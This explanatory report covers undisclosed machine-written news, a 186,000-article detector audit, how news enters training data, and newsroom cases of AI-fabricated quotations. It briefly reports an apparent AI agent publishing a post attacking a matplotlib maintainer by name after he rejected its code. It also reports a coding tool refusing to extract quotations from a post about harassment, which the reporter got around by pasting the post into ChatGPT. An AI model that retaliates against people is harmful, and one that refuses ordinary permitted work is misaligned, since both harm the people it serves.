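# Undisclosed machine-written news and its effect on readers and AI training data

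## What counts as machine-written news and how news becomes training data

Machine-written news is news or opinion text whose wording comes wholly or largely from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Mixed text is an article in which a journalist wrote some passages and a model wrote others. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) estimates that the two together make up about 9% of newly published newspaper articles. AI companies collect these articles, along with billions of other pages, to train new models.

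Saying that a newsroom "uses AI" is vague, because the phrase covers both spelling checkers and programs that draft whole articles.

### A scale of AI use

Suppose the council of an invented town, Alder Falls, votes 4–3 to close the branch library for a year of repairs if the state pays half the cost. Dana Ruiz covers the vote for the local paper.

At the bottom of the scale, Ruiz attends the meeting, writes every word of the story and checks it herself. The software only underlines a misspelling, "ammendment". In *How Transparent Should I Be About AI?*, the journalism scholar Navaroli (2026) describes using ChatGPT as a thesaurus, which belongs at about the same level.

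Transcription comes next. Ruiz records three hours of debate and software transcribes it. The quotations are still the councillors' words, but a small software error can reverse their meaning by turning "we can't lose this branch" into "we can lose this branch". She will catch that only by playing the recording back. Translation tools can make subtler errors. CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, gives the example of tools that assume doctors are men and nurses are women. It draws on research covering 97 newsroom policies, which rarely if ever offer practical guidance on working with outside tools of this kind.

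If Ruiz works from a summary, she may not have attended the meeting at all. A model condenses the transcript to ten lines, and she uses them to decide whether there is a story. If they omit the condition about state money, she will start with the wrong idea of what happened, even though every line can be true. Eileen O'Reilly, head of standards at Axios, hopes reporters will use summaries this way for council and school board meetings that too few of them cover. In *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a set of interviews in the Columbia Journalism Review, she describes reporters reading the summaries for leads and then making the calls themselves. The case is different if the paper prints the ten lines above the article, because readers then get the model's wording directly.

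In rewriting, a chatbot replaces the reporter's wording with its own. Ruiz drafts 400 words and asks a chatbot to tighten them. Her "voted to close the library if the state pays half" comes back as "approved the closure of the library", which drops the condition. She had checked her original sentence, but nobody has checked the new one unless she compares the two versions line by line.

Full drafting is at the top of the scale. An editor gives a model the agenda and the transcript and gets back 500 words with a headline. The model selects the material, orders it and writes the text. The draft includes a remark from "a longtime library patron" whom no one interviewed. Researchers call this a hallucination, a fluent statement by a model that is false or absent from its source. The editor may have checked each line against the recording, skimmed the draft or posted it unread, and the article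 looks the same to a reader in all three cases.

News is machine-written when a model drafts the whole article or heavily rewrites it. The text is mixed when a model lightly rewrites a reporter's article or adds a summary on top. There is no sharp line between the two, and newsrooms set different limits on AI use. The Asahi Shimbun, a Japanese national daily, adopted rules on 1 November 2026 that sort AI use into support, organising and generation. It will explain the use to readers when generation plays a large part in the text, data or structure, according to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026). O'Reilly told CJR that Axios publishes no text from generative AI, though its reporters may take suggestions for headlines. The New York Times is stricter with freelancers, who may not use such tools even to "clean up" or "rephrase" their writing, according to Arab News'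 *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026).

Newsroom limits on AI use also change over time. In 2023 the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, barred its journalists from publishing AI-generated text and told them to treat AI output as "unvetted source material", according to Popular Science's *Associated Press sets its first AI rules for journalists*. Its revised rules of July 2026 allow AI help with translation, document summaries, headlines and story summaries, with a journalist reviewing every output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026).

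CJR found that most newsrooms with AI policies explicitly ban using generative AI for writing. The 9% estimate could still be consistent with this finding, because many newspapers may have no AI policy.

De-Lima-Santos and colleagues found that almost every set of guidelines across newsrooms in 17 countries requires human supervision, according to *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms. The same study cites research in which journalists took on new monitoring and quality-control tasks, which reduces the time that the tools save. An editor with one hour to review twelve drafts will probably not replay a three-hour recording to check one of them.

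In *FAccT-Checked*, a review of research on AI in journalism, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) divide editorial authority into decision rights (who chooses what gets published), epistemic warrant (whose claims to knowledge count as legitimate) and responsibility (who can be held to account). They argue that editorial judgment drifts toward language models through habit and workflow, without anyone deciding that it should. By the final step of the Alder Falls story, the model does much of the choosing. Editorial responsibility means that a named person or company answers for what an outlet publishes, including errors. It stays with the newspaper whatever software was used, because a model cannot be sued, dismissed or embarrassed.

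### Template software in the 2010s

News agencies published automated articles long before language models could write them. In June 2014 AP announced that software from Automated Insights would produce its reports on company earnings. Poynter (2014) reported that AP's managing editor expected to go from 300 manual stories a quarter to as many as 4,400. AP's *Automated earnings stories multiply* puts the output reached at more than 3,000 a quarter.

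Roush (2015) relays an account of the process in *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories*. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research reviewed regulatory filings, share prices and press releases, and built a feed of the numbers AP had asked for. A program called Wordsmith then assembled the stories by filling gaps in phrasing that people had settled in advance. It followed rules that an AP editor, Philana Patterson, and her colleagues had helped set. Under such a rule, the program might print "beat expectations" if profit per share was above the analysts' forecast and "fell short of expectations" if it was below.

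Patterson told Talking Biz News that, after testing, almost all errors came from a wrong number entered at the start, and that the automated stories had far fewer mistakes than the manual ones. She oversaw the project, so her account is not independent, but it is plausible because a template cannot invent a quotation. Subject matter was also tightly limited. *On Controlled Change* (2025) reports that the Washington Post's bot for the 2016 Olympics covered only scores, medal counts and similar data.

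A language model writes without a template. It calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. This lets it write up a council debate, which no earnings template could do. But it can also produce a false sentence from a correct transcript, or a different article from the same transcript on a second run. An editor can trace a wrong figure in a template story to the data feed, but can't trace a library patron the model invented to any source.

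### What an outlet can tell its readers

Some of the template stories carried a simple form of disclosure, meaning a statement on the article itself that tells readers the outlet used AI and how. For example, an automated AP report on Apple's quarterly earnings ended with a line signed in the software's name, according to Strategic Finance's *Robot analysts and robot reporters*.

A disclosure is more informative when it says how AI was used. "We used AI to help produce this article" would be true of Ruiz's story at nearly every step of the scale, while "A language model drafted this article from a transcript, and Dana Ruiz checked it against the recording" identifies the exact step. Poynter (2025), a journalism institute, recommends that outlets explain how they used AI and how a human verified the result, and that they take responsibility for mistakes the AI causes. Navaroli would go further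 and have journalists name the product, show the prompts and explain what they did with the output.

A site-wide AI policy is a standing page of rules. Under the policy at OPB, a public broadcaster in Oregon, AI may help with research or transcription but makes no editorial decisions. OpenNews' *Creating a Public AI Policy for Your Newsroom* compares many such pages, including those of ProPublica and the Guardian, which promise to label AI-assisted content, and MIT Technology Review, which promises that its writers will not draft with generative AI. A reader of the library story can learn from a policy what the paper permits, but not how that story was produced. The public page may also leave out detail, since newsrooms often keep longer internal rules for staff. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish outlet Zetland, told CJR that he doubts anyone ever looks at his company's policy.

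A byline names the author and, by convention, someone who takes responsibility for the work. "By Dana Ruiz" could appear on any of the five versions. A byline can also name software. Media Innovation published its report on the Asahi rules under the byline "AIbot", which gives readers no person to hold responsible for the facts.

Other notices come after publication. A correction identifies and fixes a particular error without withdrawing the article. The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), a conference summary, ends with a correction to an earlier version, which had credited a Reuters journalist with a remark by Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi of the Colonist Report. Readers learn what was wrong but usually not why, so the correction of a hallucinated quotation can read exactly like the correction of a mix-up in someone's notes.

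An editor's note is wider, and lets editors explain how an article came about or what went wrong with it. A retraction withdraws the article, so readers should not rely on any of it. One text can serve as both. In *Editor’s Note* (2026), the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had fabricated, and acknowledged that publishing them broke its written policy. An outlet can also rewrite or delete a page without notice.

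Much of this depends on custom. The Society of Professional Journalists is now revising its voluntary ethics code for the first time since 2014, according to ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026).

### From article to training data

Suppose the Alder Falls paper posts the fully drafted version, including the invented patron, on Tuesday and corrects it on Thursday. The page contains the article, menus, advertisements, a byline and perhaps a disclosure. Other sites may republish the text.

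News can reach AI developers through crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save a copy of each. Some crawlers belong to AI companies, and others to organisations such as Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives its copies away. A publisher can list the crawlers it wants to keep out in a file called robots.txt, and IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, suggests names to include. But crawlers can ignore this request or use a false name. Publishers are therefore moving to lists that admit only approved crawlers, according to *生成AI対策の連合体に朝日新聞が参加* (アヨハタ, 2026), a Japanese newsletter on publishing. It also reports that two US senators introduced a bill on 18 November 2026 to ban bots that disguise their identity or purpose. Developers can also license text, as OpenAI did in 2023 with part of AP's archive, which it licensed for training.

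Filtering software then strips out menus and advertisements, removes duplicates and discards pages that score poorly on some measure of quality. The remaining pages form a web corpus, a large collection used to train language models. Stripping out the menus can also remove a disclosure in a sidebar or footer.

Then comes pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text of the corpus. The software shows the model a stretch of text, has it assign probabilities to the next token, and compares these with the token that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, for each token is

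loss = −ln p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

If the model gives "library" a probability of 0.2 after "voted to close the branch", the loss is about 1.61. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.69. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. One article barely changes the weights. But the formula doesn't distinguish true text from false, or human writing from machine writing, so the model is trained to predict the invented patron's remark in the same way as the vote count.

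If a crawler copies an article on Wednesday and the publisher corrects it on Thursday, the crawler's copy stays uncorrected. A later crawl may pick up the corrected page, so a corpus may contain both versions. After training, the model contains no entry for the article that anyone could edit.

### Retrieval

A model can also use the article without being trained on it, through retrieval. If someone asks a chatbot whether the Alder Falls library is closing, the chatbot's software runs a search, fetches the paper's page and adds the text to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes an answer, often with a link. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the page affects only that answer. If the software fetches the page again on Friday, it gets the corrected version.

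The two routes can require separate permissions. OpenAI, for example, has used the crawler GPTBot to gather training data and OAI-SearchBot for search, so a publisher can block the first and allow the second. Contracts can differ too. On 2 December 2026, AP (2026) announced an agreement with Apple that makes AP news available to users of Siri AI, which looks closer to retrieval than to the training licence AP gave OpenAI.

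Retrieval also makes it unclear who is responsible for a chatbot's answers. Chris Moran of the Guardian, speaking at the Reuters Institute conference, doubted that such answers count as Guardian journalism merely because they draw on the Guardian's archive. No editor commissions or edits them. They also come out differently each time, so a publisher can correct the source page but has no single published answer to correct.

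### Two concerns

Readers can't take a model's role into account if nobody discloses it. Someone who knew that a model had drafted the library story might look more closely at the unnamed patron. In a 2025 University of Minnesota survey that OpenNews cites, 52% of 1,128 respondents called it "very important" that newsrooms disclose AI use in writing article text, even when humans had verified the information. Martin Schori, formerly head of AI at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, told CJR that most people care little which tools a newsroom uses but want to know whether a journalist makes the bigger decisions and who is responsible. That is one editor's impression, but readers can't get that information from a byline alone.

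Corpus builders also have difficulty separating out machine-written news that nobody has labeled. They have reason to limit it, because models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models can lose quality and variety, an effect researchers call model collapse. They could use a clear label to do this if it survived filtering. Without one, they have to guess from the wording or the site's reputation, and an ordinary local newspaper gives little cause for suspicion.

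## The audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles

Jenna Russell of the University of Maryland and seven co-authors produced the 9% estimate by running articles from 1,528 American newspapers through an AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it. They posted their paper, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, in October 2025, revised it that November and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting. Some figures changed between versions, so early press coverage doesn't always match the final paper.

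### How the authors collected and labelled the articles

Russell and colleagues started from a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept those that were online and had a working RSS feed, a machine-readable list of a site's latest articles. About twice a week from 15 June to 15 September 2025, their software downloaded up to 50 new articles from each paper, for a total of 186,507. The sample excludes print-only papers and most sites without feeds. Every article counts equally, regardless of how many people read it, so the 9% is a share of what newspapers published rather than of what Americans read.

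The audit used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check each article. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) explains how the company trains it in *How do we know if writing is AI?*. A neural network learns to tell human text, such as articles from before 2020, from language models' imitations of the same passages. Engineers then test the network on human text it hasn't seen, add the passages it got wrong to the training set and train it again. They also set a strict threshold for calling a text AI, so the detector wrongly flags less human text but misses more machine-written text. Goldsmith-Pinkham, an economist, received $5,000 of free credits from Pangram for his own research with the tool.

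Pangram cuts a long article into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into a label. Russell and her co-authors reduced the company's seven labels to three and got 90.9% human-written, 5.2% AI-generated and 3.9% mixed. The mixed category includes articles in which some segments look human and others machine-written, but also articles labelled "possibly AI" or "likely AI", which Pangram could not classify confidently. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) based its main estimate only on essays that a detector labelled AI-written with high confidence. By a similar standard, the newspaper figure would be nearer 5% than the 9% obtained by including mixed articles.

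### Where the AI text appeared

Rates differed widely by size of paper, topic and language.

| Articles | Labelled AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Religion | 5.3% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
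| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

The gap between large and small papers is less clear than it appears in the table. Circulation figures, mostly from 2019, were available for only about half the papers, and just 24 of those had a circulation above 100,000. The rates for individual papers averaged 8.5% among the smaller papers and 5.0% among the larger ones. The medians were much closer, at 2.9% and 1.8%, and a rank-based test found no significant difference. It looks as though a minority of small papers use AI heavily and pull up the average, while many of the rest use little or none.

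Weather reports contribute only about 0.2 of the 9.1 percentage points because they make up just 0.76% of the sample, though they are an obvious candidate for automation, as earnings reports were in the 2010s. The topic labels are rough, since a language model assigned them and its labels matched human labels 77% of the time.

The detector flagged more than 15% of articles from the owners Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but less than 1% from Hearst and Nash Holdings. Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, which reports the first version of the paper, gives 20.9% for Boone and 13.4% for Advance Publications. The detector flagged 67.7% of Boone's science and technology articles, 55.7% of its lifestyle articles, and 81% of Advance's weather stories. Russell and colleagues note the irony that Advance's local news company was meanwhile suing the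 AI developer Cohere over the use of its articles as training data. A developer that trained on Advance's 2025 articles would also be training on some machine-written text.

Spanish-language articles account for about four-fifths of the AI use outside English. Machine translation is one possible explanation, because a translation program also chooses the words. In a test of this explanation, GPT-4.1 translated 300 English articles into 12 languages, and Pangram checked the translations. Of the 100 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written in English, it flagged 4 in Spanish and 28 in Japanese. So translation of human-written articles probably explains little of the 31%, at least for Spanish, although other translation software could behave differently.

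Newspapers also republish one another's work. In the audit, 16,580 articles closely resembled others in the sample. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the near-exact copies and 14.3% of the looser variants as AI-generated. Software that removes duplicates from a web corpus catches exact copies more easily than looser variants, so the variants are more likely to reach a model's training data.

### Opinion pages

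The opinion dataset contains 44,803 pieces that the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post published between August 2022 and September 2025. The flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025 it was 4.6%, compared with 0.7% for news articles in the same papers. The Post had the widest gap (5.5% of opinion pieces against 0.6% of news articles), followed by the Journal (5.0% against 0.7%) and the Times (2.9% against 1.8%).

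About 86% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed rather than fully machine-written, which is less serious but harder to interpret. Most of the flagged pieces were by occasional contributors such as politicians, executives and scientists. The rate among veteran columnists was below 0.5%. The audit's suggested explanation is that guests lack the editorial routines and support of a newsroom.

The news site Semafor ran a smaller count in August 2026, which Mark (2026) reposted on an investment blog as *AI writing already appearing on NYT, WSJ, WASHPOST opinion pages*. Of 310 guest pieces from one month at the three papers, Pangram labelled 10 as AI and another 40 as partly AI, or 16% altogether. That is well above the audit's 4.6%, but the two figures don't show how much AI use grew, because Semafor looked only at guest writers, whom the audit had already found to be the heavier users of AI.

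### Disclosure

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for a statement disclosing AI use. Seven articles (3.5%) had one. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 2% and 7%. The first version of the paper reported disclosures in 5 of 100 articles, a figure that still appears in its conference record.

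Sampling one article per paper gives a tiny weekly the same weight as a site that labels hundreds of stories. Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*, reports that PennLive, an Advance site, ended one weather story with a note that generative AI had produced the first draft and staff had reviewed and edited it. If Advance adds such notes consistently, the share of all flagged articles with a disclosure could be higher than 3.5%.

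According to the paper's introduction, only 12 of the 200 newspapers have any public policy on AI, but its own table lists 14, of which 12 allow AI and 2 prohibit it. The abstract's claim that 94.0% of publishers "did not disclose AI use" combines the 2 newspapers that ban AI with the 186 that have no public policy, so it describes standing rules on websites rather than labels on articles. Both newspapers with a ban had a flagged article in the sample, possibly because a writer broke the rules, the detector was wrong or the text came from outside the newsroom.

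Some of the AI text may come from outside the newsroom, because local papers often reprint press releases. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) gives Pangram's own count for PR Newswire, the largest American distributor. In June 2026, 48% of PR Newswire's releases contained AI text, roughly double the rate a year earlier, when the newspaper audit was starting. An editor who pastes in a release may not know that a model wrote it. Sources can also send machine-written quotations. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram separately on long quotations. Among articles that had any, it flagged at least one quotation in 3.4% of those labelled human and 23.9% of those flagged as AI.

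### Factual errors

The audit also included a fact-check of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. At least one hallucinated claim appeared in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones, a ratio the abstract gives as 8.2. With samples this small, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 20, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

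In one AI-labelled report on a commissioners' meeting, most of the quotations do not appear in the transcript, though some resemble what people said. Another article, about its own newspaper's history, says that the paper prints five days a week when it prints two. These look like typical model errors. A third example is less convincing. A sentence beginning "We know that" puts 52% of adult women on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the figure is 19%. This reads like a speaker's remark, and if someone did say it, the newspaper failed to check a claim that no model invented. The "hallucinations" counted in the audit seem closer to factual errors of any origin, which would also explain how human-written articles could contain them.

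Neither the paper nor its appendix reports matching the two samples by topic or outlet. AI-labelled articles come disproportionately from small newspapers, which may have fewer editors and make more mistakes whether or not they use AI. A better test would compare articles on the same topic from the same newspaper, using checkers who don't know the labels. The paper doesn't say whether its checkers knew the labels. Its result is good evidence that AI-labelled articles contain more errors, but weaker evidence that AI caused the whole difference.

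If the two error rates held across the whole sample, AI-labelled articles with errors would make up about 2% of all articles, and human-labelled articles with errors about 4.5%. Someone building a training corpus who removed all the AI-labelled articles would therefore keep most of the articles with errors.

### How accurate the detector is

All of these results depend on Pangram. The audit's main test of its accuracy uses articles from before December 2022, which people almost certainly wrote without ChatGPT. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 such opinion pieces, a false positive rate (the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags) of 0.10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.23%. Pangram reports a rate of 0.001% for news, a hundred times lower. All 5,029 pieces came from three national papers, so the rate for small-town news could differ.

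The audit also examined 20,132 articles by ten reporters, most of them veterans, who each had at least three flagged articles in the summer of 2025. The flagged share of their work was close to zero before November 2022, then rose to 15.7% in 2023 and 40.4% in 2025. If the detector were reacting to their personal styles, it should have flagged their older work too. None of the ten told readers about using AI, and none answered the audit team's emails. They were chosen because of their flagged articles, so they are not typical reporters, but their record makes a widespread problem with false positives less likely.

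The comparison with GPTZero, a rival detector, is less reassuring. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 490 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written, but on only 392 of 500 that it had labelled AI-generated, for 88.2% agreement overall. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to how each product treats mixed text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the paper counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI, so the 108 other articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated were ones GPTZero labelled human.

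Independent tests mostly support the low false positive rate. The economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas put it at 0.08% in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), according to the audit. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, found one false positive among 5,000 old scientific abstracts. Epoch AI, a research group, found none among 495 passages from blogs, fiction and science. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also reports none among 200 human texts from a collection that includes news. But a detector that wrongly flagged one human text in 200 would still make no errors in a test of that size more than a third of the time.

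Missed AI text is a bigger problem. Epoch AI found that Pangram caught all 297 passages that models wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10% when the model had five samples of an author's work to imitate. When Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite abstracts, the miss rate was 6.5% for GPT-5 and 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from 2026. Both tests used Pangram 3.3.2, while the audit used version 2.0, and neither included news, but they suggest that the audit's 9% is more likely to be too low than too high. The differences between models also make yearly audits harder to compare, because a fall in the flagged share could mean only that reporters had switched to a model the detector doesn't recognise.

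Pangram also has a stake in the findings. Four of the authors, including the company's two founders, worked there, according to Maryland Today. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future* reports that the company has since signed deals with Substack and NewsGuard and raised $9 million. Finding undisclosed AI text throughout American newspapers is good advertising for a company that sells detection. That is a reason to give more weight to tests by outsiders, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the authors released their code and links to the articles. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth describes changing his mind after consulting independent computer scientists. He now accepts that Pangram is accurate on entirely AI-generated text, but still distrusts company-reported error rates in real-world use.

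### What a flag means for one article

A false positive rate of 0.1% does not mean that 99.9% of flags are correct. That share also depends on how common AI text is among the articles tested:

share of flags that are correct = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of articles that are AI-written, s is the detector's sensitivity (the share of AI-written articles it flags), and f is its false positive rate.

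If 9% of 100,000 articles are AI-written, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 8,100 of the 9,000 AI-written articles and 91 of the 91,000 human-written ones, so about 99% of its flags would be correct. If only 0.7% are AI-written, roughly the flagged share of news articles at the three national papers, it would flag 630 of the 700 AI-written articles and 99 of the 99,300 human-written ones. About 86% of its flags would then be correct, and roughly one in seven would fall on an article written without AI.

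The result depends heavily on the false positive rate, which nobody knows exactly. The table keeps the sensitivity at 90% and compares the results using Pangram's own false positive rate, the audit's estimate, and the two ends of that estimate's confidence interval.

| False positive rate | Correct flags if 9% are AI-written | Correct flags if 0.7% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (Pangram's figure) | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
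| 0.04% | 99.6% | 94% |
| 0.10% (audit's estimate) | 98.9% | 86% |
| 0.23% | 97.5% | 73% |

Among the 5,029 old opinion pieces, where the share of AI text was presumably zero, every flag was wrong.

Errors like these do much less harm to an estimate for thousands of articles, because researchers can correct for them. Subtracting the false positives and scaling up for the misses gives

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

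For the audit's 9.1%, this comes to (9.1 − 0.1) / (90 − 0.1), or about 10%. If the detector caught only 60% of AI text, the true share would be about 15%. Mistakes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If GPTZero was right every time it disagreed with Pangram, the audit would have to remove about a fifth of the articles in its AI-generated category and add 2% of the far more numerous human-labelled ones. Leaving mixed articles aside, the AI share would rise only from 5.2% to about 5.9%.

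Comparisons between groups need more care, since a detector might make more mistakes on some kinds of writing than on others. Russell and colleagues argue that this isn't a problem for comparing topics, because they found no significant difference between topics in the opinion pieces from 2022 but a clear one in 2025. However, the detector flagged only five pieces from 2022, too few to reveal much of a pattern.

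Nobody can apply a statistical correction to a single writer. A person's style may set off the detector in article after article, so ten flags on one author are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Running the same text through the same product again adds no evidence. A flag also can't show whether a model drafted the piece, an editor used one to tighten it or a press office supplied the wording. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* that one New York Times contributor denied using AI at all after Pangram flagged more than 70% of an essay. The audit draws no conclusions about individual journalists. It recommends that reporters keep notes or logs of their AI use as they write, which would be much better evidence in such a dispute than a detector score.

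## Invented quotations and book titles, and how newsrooms corrected them

Anyone with access to the source can check a quotation, whereas an AI-text detector can only estimate who wrote a passage. In the first half of 2026, readers, other journalists and one of the people misquoted checked quotations and found fabricated ones at Ars Technica, the New York Times, the Danish daily Berlingske and the European publisher Mediahuis. The writers were real people, unlike the invented freelancers who have fooled other outlets, and the false quotations came from AI tools they used.

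### From a blog post to a false quotation

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account named MJ Rathbun, which he took to be an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks). A post attacking him by name then appeared on the account's website, and Shambaugh described the episode on his blog. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* cautions that a person could have been posing as the agent.

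Ars Technica published its story on Friday 13 February under the names of Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor. It credited several quotations to Shambaugh's blog. In one, he supposedly predicted that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media found that the blog contained no such sentence. In a passage that Techdirt reprinted, Shambaugh wrote that Ars had not contacted him and that the quotations "never existed".

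Edwards posted an explanation on the social network Bluesky that Sunday. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running tracker of newsroom AI mistakes for the trade publication Press Gazette, quotes much of it. By his account, Edwards was ill and was adding material from the blog post to an existing draft. He tried to extract verbatim passages for his outline with an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the tool refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". He put the paraphrase in his outline notes, then moved it into the draft as quotation without comparing it with the blog post.

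The mistake seems to have gone unnoticed in the outline. Edwards meant the outline to hold verbatim extracts, so a reworded sentence there would have looked like one. This explanation relies on his own account, and nobody has published the chat log. Edwards called the false quotations paraphrases, while Shambaugh thought they were hallucinations, so it is also unclear how closely they followed anything Shambaugh had written. Either way, Edwards could have caught the problem in under a minute by searching the blog page for a few words from each quotation.

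### The retraction, the firing and the new rule

According to 404 Media, Ars took the article down the same Friday, and for a time the link led to an error page. Editor-in-chief Ken Fisher published his note on Sunday afternoon. But TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to Sunday. If 404 Media is right, readers who had seen the story waited about two days to learn what was wrong with it.

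Fisher acknowledged in the note that an AI tool had generated the quotations, and he apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. He said a review of recent work had found no other cases. He did not name the tool or explain how its words came to be published. Edwards gave both details, and wrote that management had told him not to comment until it had commented itself.

On 27 February Aurich Lawson, the site's creative director, closed the readers' comment thread on the affair. He wrote that Ars had finished its review, had taken "the appropriate internal steps" and did not discuss personnel decisions. By the next day Edwards's staff biography was in the past tense. Harrison Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Ars had dismissed Edwards.

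Ars already had a rule against publishing AI-generated material, except in clearly labelled demonstrations. But Edwards insisted that he and Orland had written the article themselves, and a reporter could easily have thought that the rule didn't cover a tool for collecting quotations. The updated guidelines, which Tobitt quotes, close that gap by barring reporters from using AI to "generate, extract, or summarise" material that they then attribute to a named source. The ban covers paraphrases and descriptions of someone's views as well as direct quotations, so a reporter can't satisfy it by deleting the quotation marks.

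Ars's rule seems to forbid reporters from even using a model to find the right passage in a three-hour transcript. ProPublica is less strict and treats anything AI produces as unverified source material that its staff must confirm independently. Ars's rule is easier to follow because a reporter either used AI on the quotation or didn't, whereas she can verify something well or badly. An editor can't tell from the finished draft alone whether she followed either rule.

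### Summaries that became quotations elsewhere

The New York Times made a similar mistake two months later. On 14 April its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, quoted the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" in a March speech and demanding that they resign that night and run in by-elections. The quotation appeared in print on page A7 and stayed on the website until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. A reader had apparently challenged it under Stevis-Gridneff's Bluesky post on 15 April.

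The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, is unusually specific about the cause. The remark was an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views "that A.I. rendered as a quotation", and the reporter should have checked it. The Times replaced it with a passage from an April speech, in which Poilievre said he wanted constituents to be able to petition to remove a member who changes parties. He was not demanding immediate resignation, so the false quotation misrepresented his position as well as his tone. The correction came 17 days late, too late to change the printed paper or any copies that web crawlers had already made.

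Peter Vandermeersch, one of the most senior figures at Mediahuis, had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC, run Mediahuis's Irish division and then become the company's fellow for "Journalism and Society", a post in which he wrote newsletters about the press. Menno van den Bos, a journalist working for NRC, which Mediahuis owns, could not trace some of Vandermeersch's quotations. According to the Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026), NRC's investigation found dozens of quotations, spread across 15 of 53 posts, that did not appear in the articles and studies Vandermeersch had cited. Seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had not made the statements in those sources and could not recall making them elsewhere.

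In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch says he used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Notebook to summarise reports, trusted the summaries and wrote from them. He says he should have presented the words as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted rejects this in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), arguing that words nobody had spoken could not be paraphrased. Vandermeersch had attributed quotations to eight experts from a special issue of CJR, but none of them appeared in it, so removing the quotation marks would have left readers just as misinformed about its contents.

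He also admits that he knew some quotations were wrong and did not correct them. According to Tobitt, he found the errors in late 2025, months before NRC published its findings in March.

In May 2026 Berlingske covered a report by Denmark's official economic advisers on whether to protect drinking water by purifying it or by banning pesticides. The journalist used an internal AI tool that was supposed to summarise what experts had said in an earlier Berlingske article. According to Tobitt, that article was not included, and without it the tool made up its results.

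A journalist at the rival paper Information could not find two of the three professors cited in the story. According to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026), the third was real but worked at a different university and had never spoken to Berlingske. Berlingske deleted a seven-paragraph section and corrected two quotations. One had the advisers saying that purification would have to become very cheap to be preferable to a ban. In the actual report, the same sentence includes the qualification that both cost estimates are uncertain. A reader who knew the report only roughly would probably not have noticed the difference.

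### The Sun-Times reading list

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a 64-page summer supplement with a reading list of 15 titles, 10 of which did not exist. The authors were real, which made the list believable. For example, it credited Isabel Allende with a novel called *Tidewater Dreams* that she never wrote. Readers began posting pictures of the page two days later.

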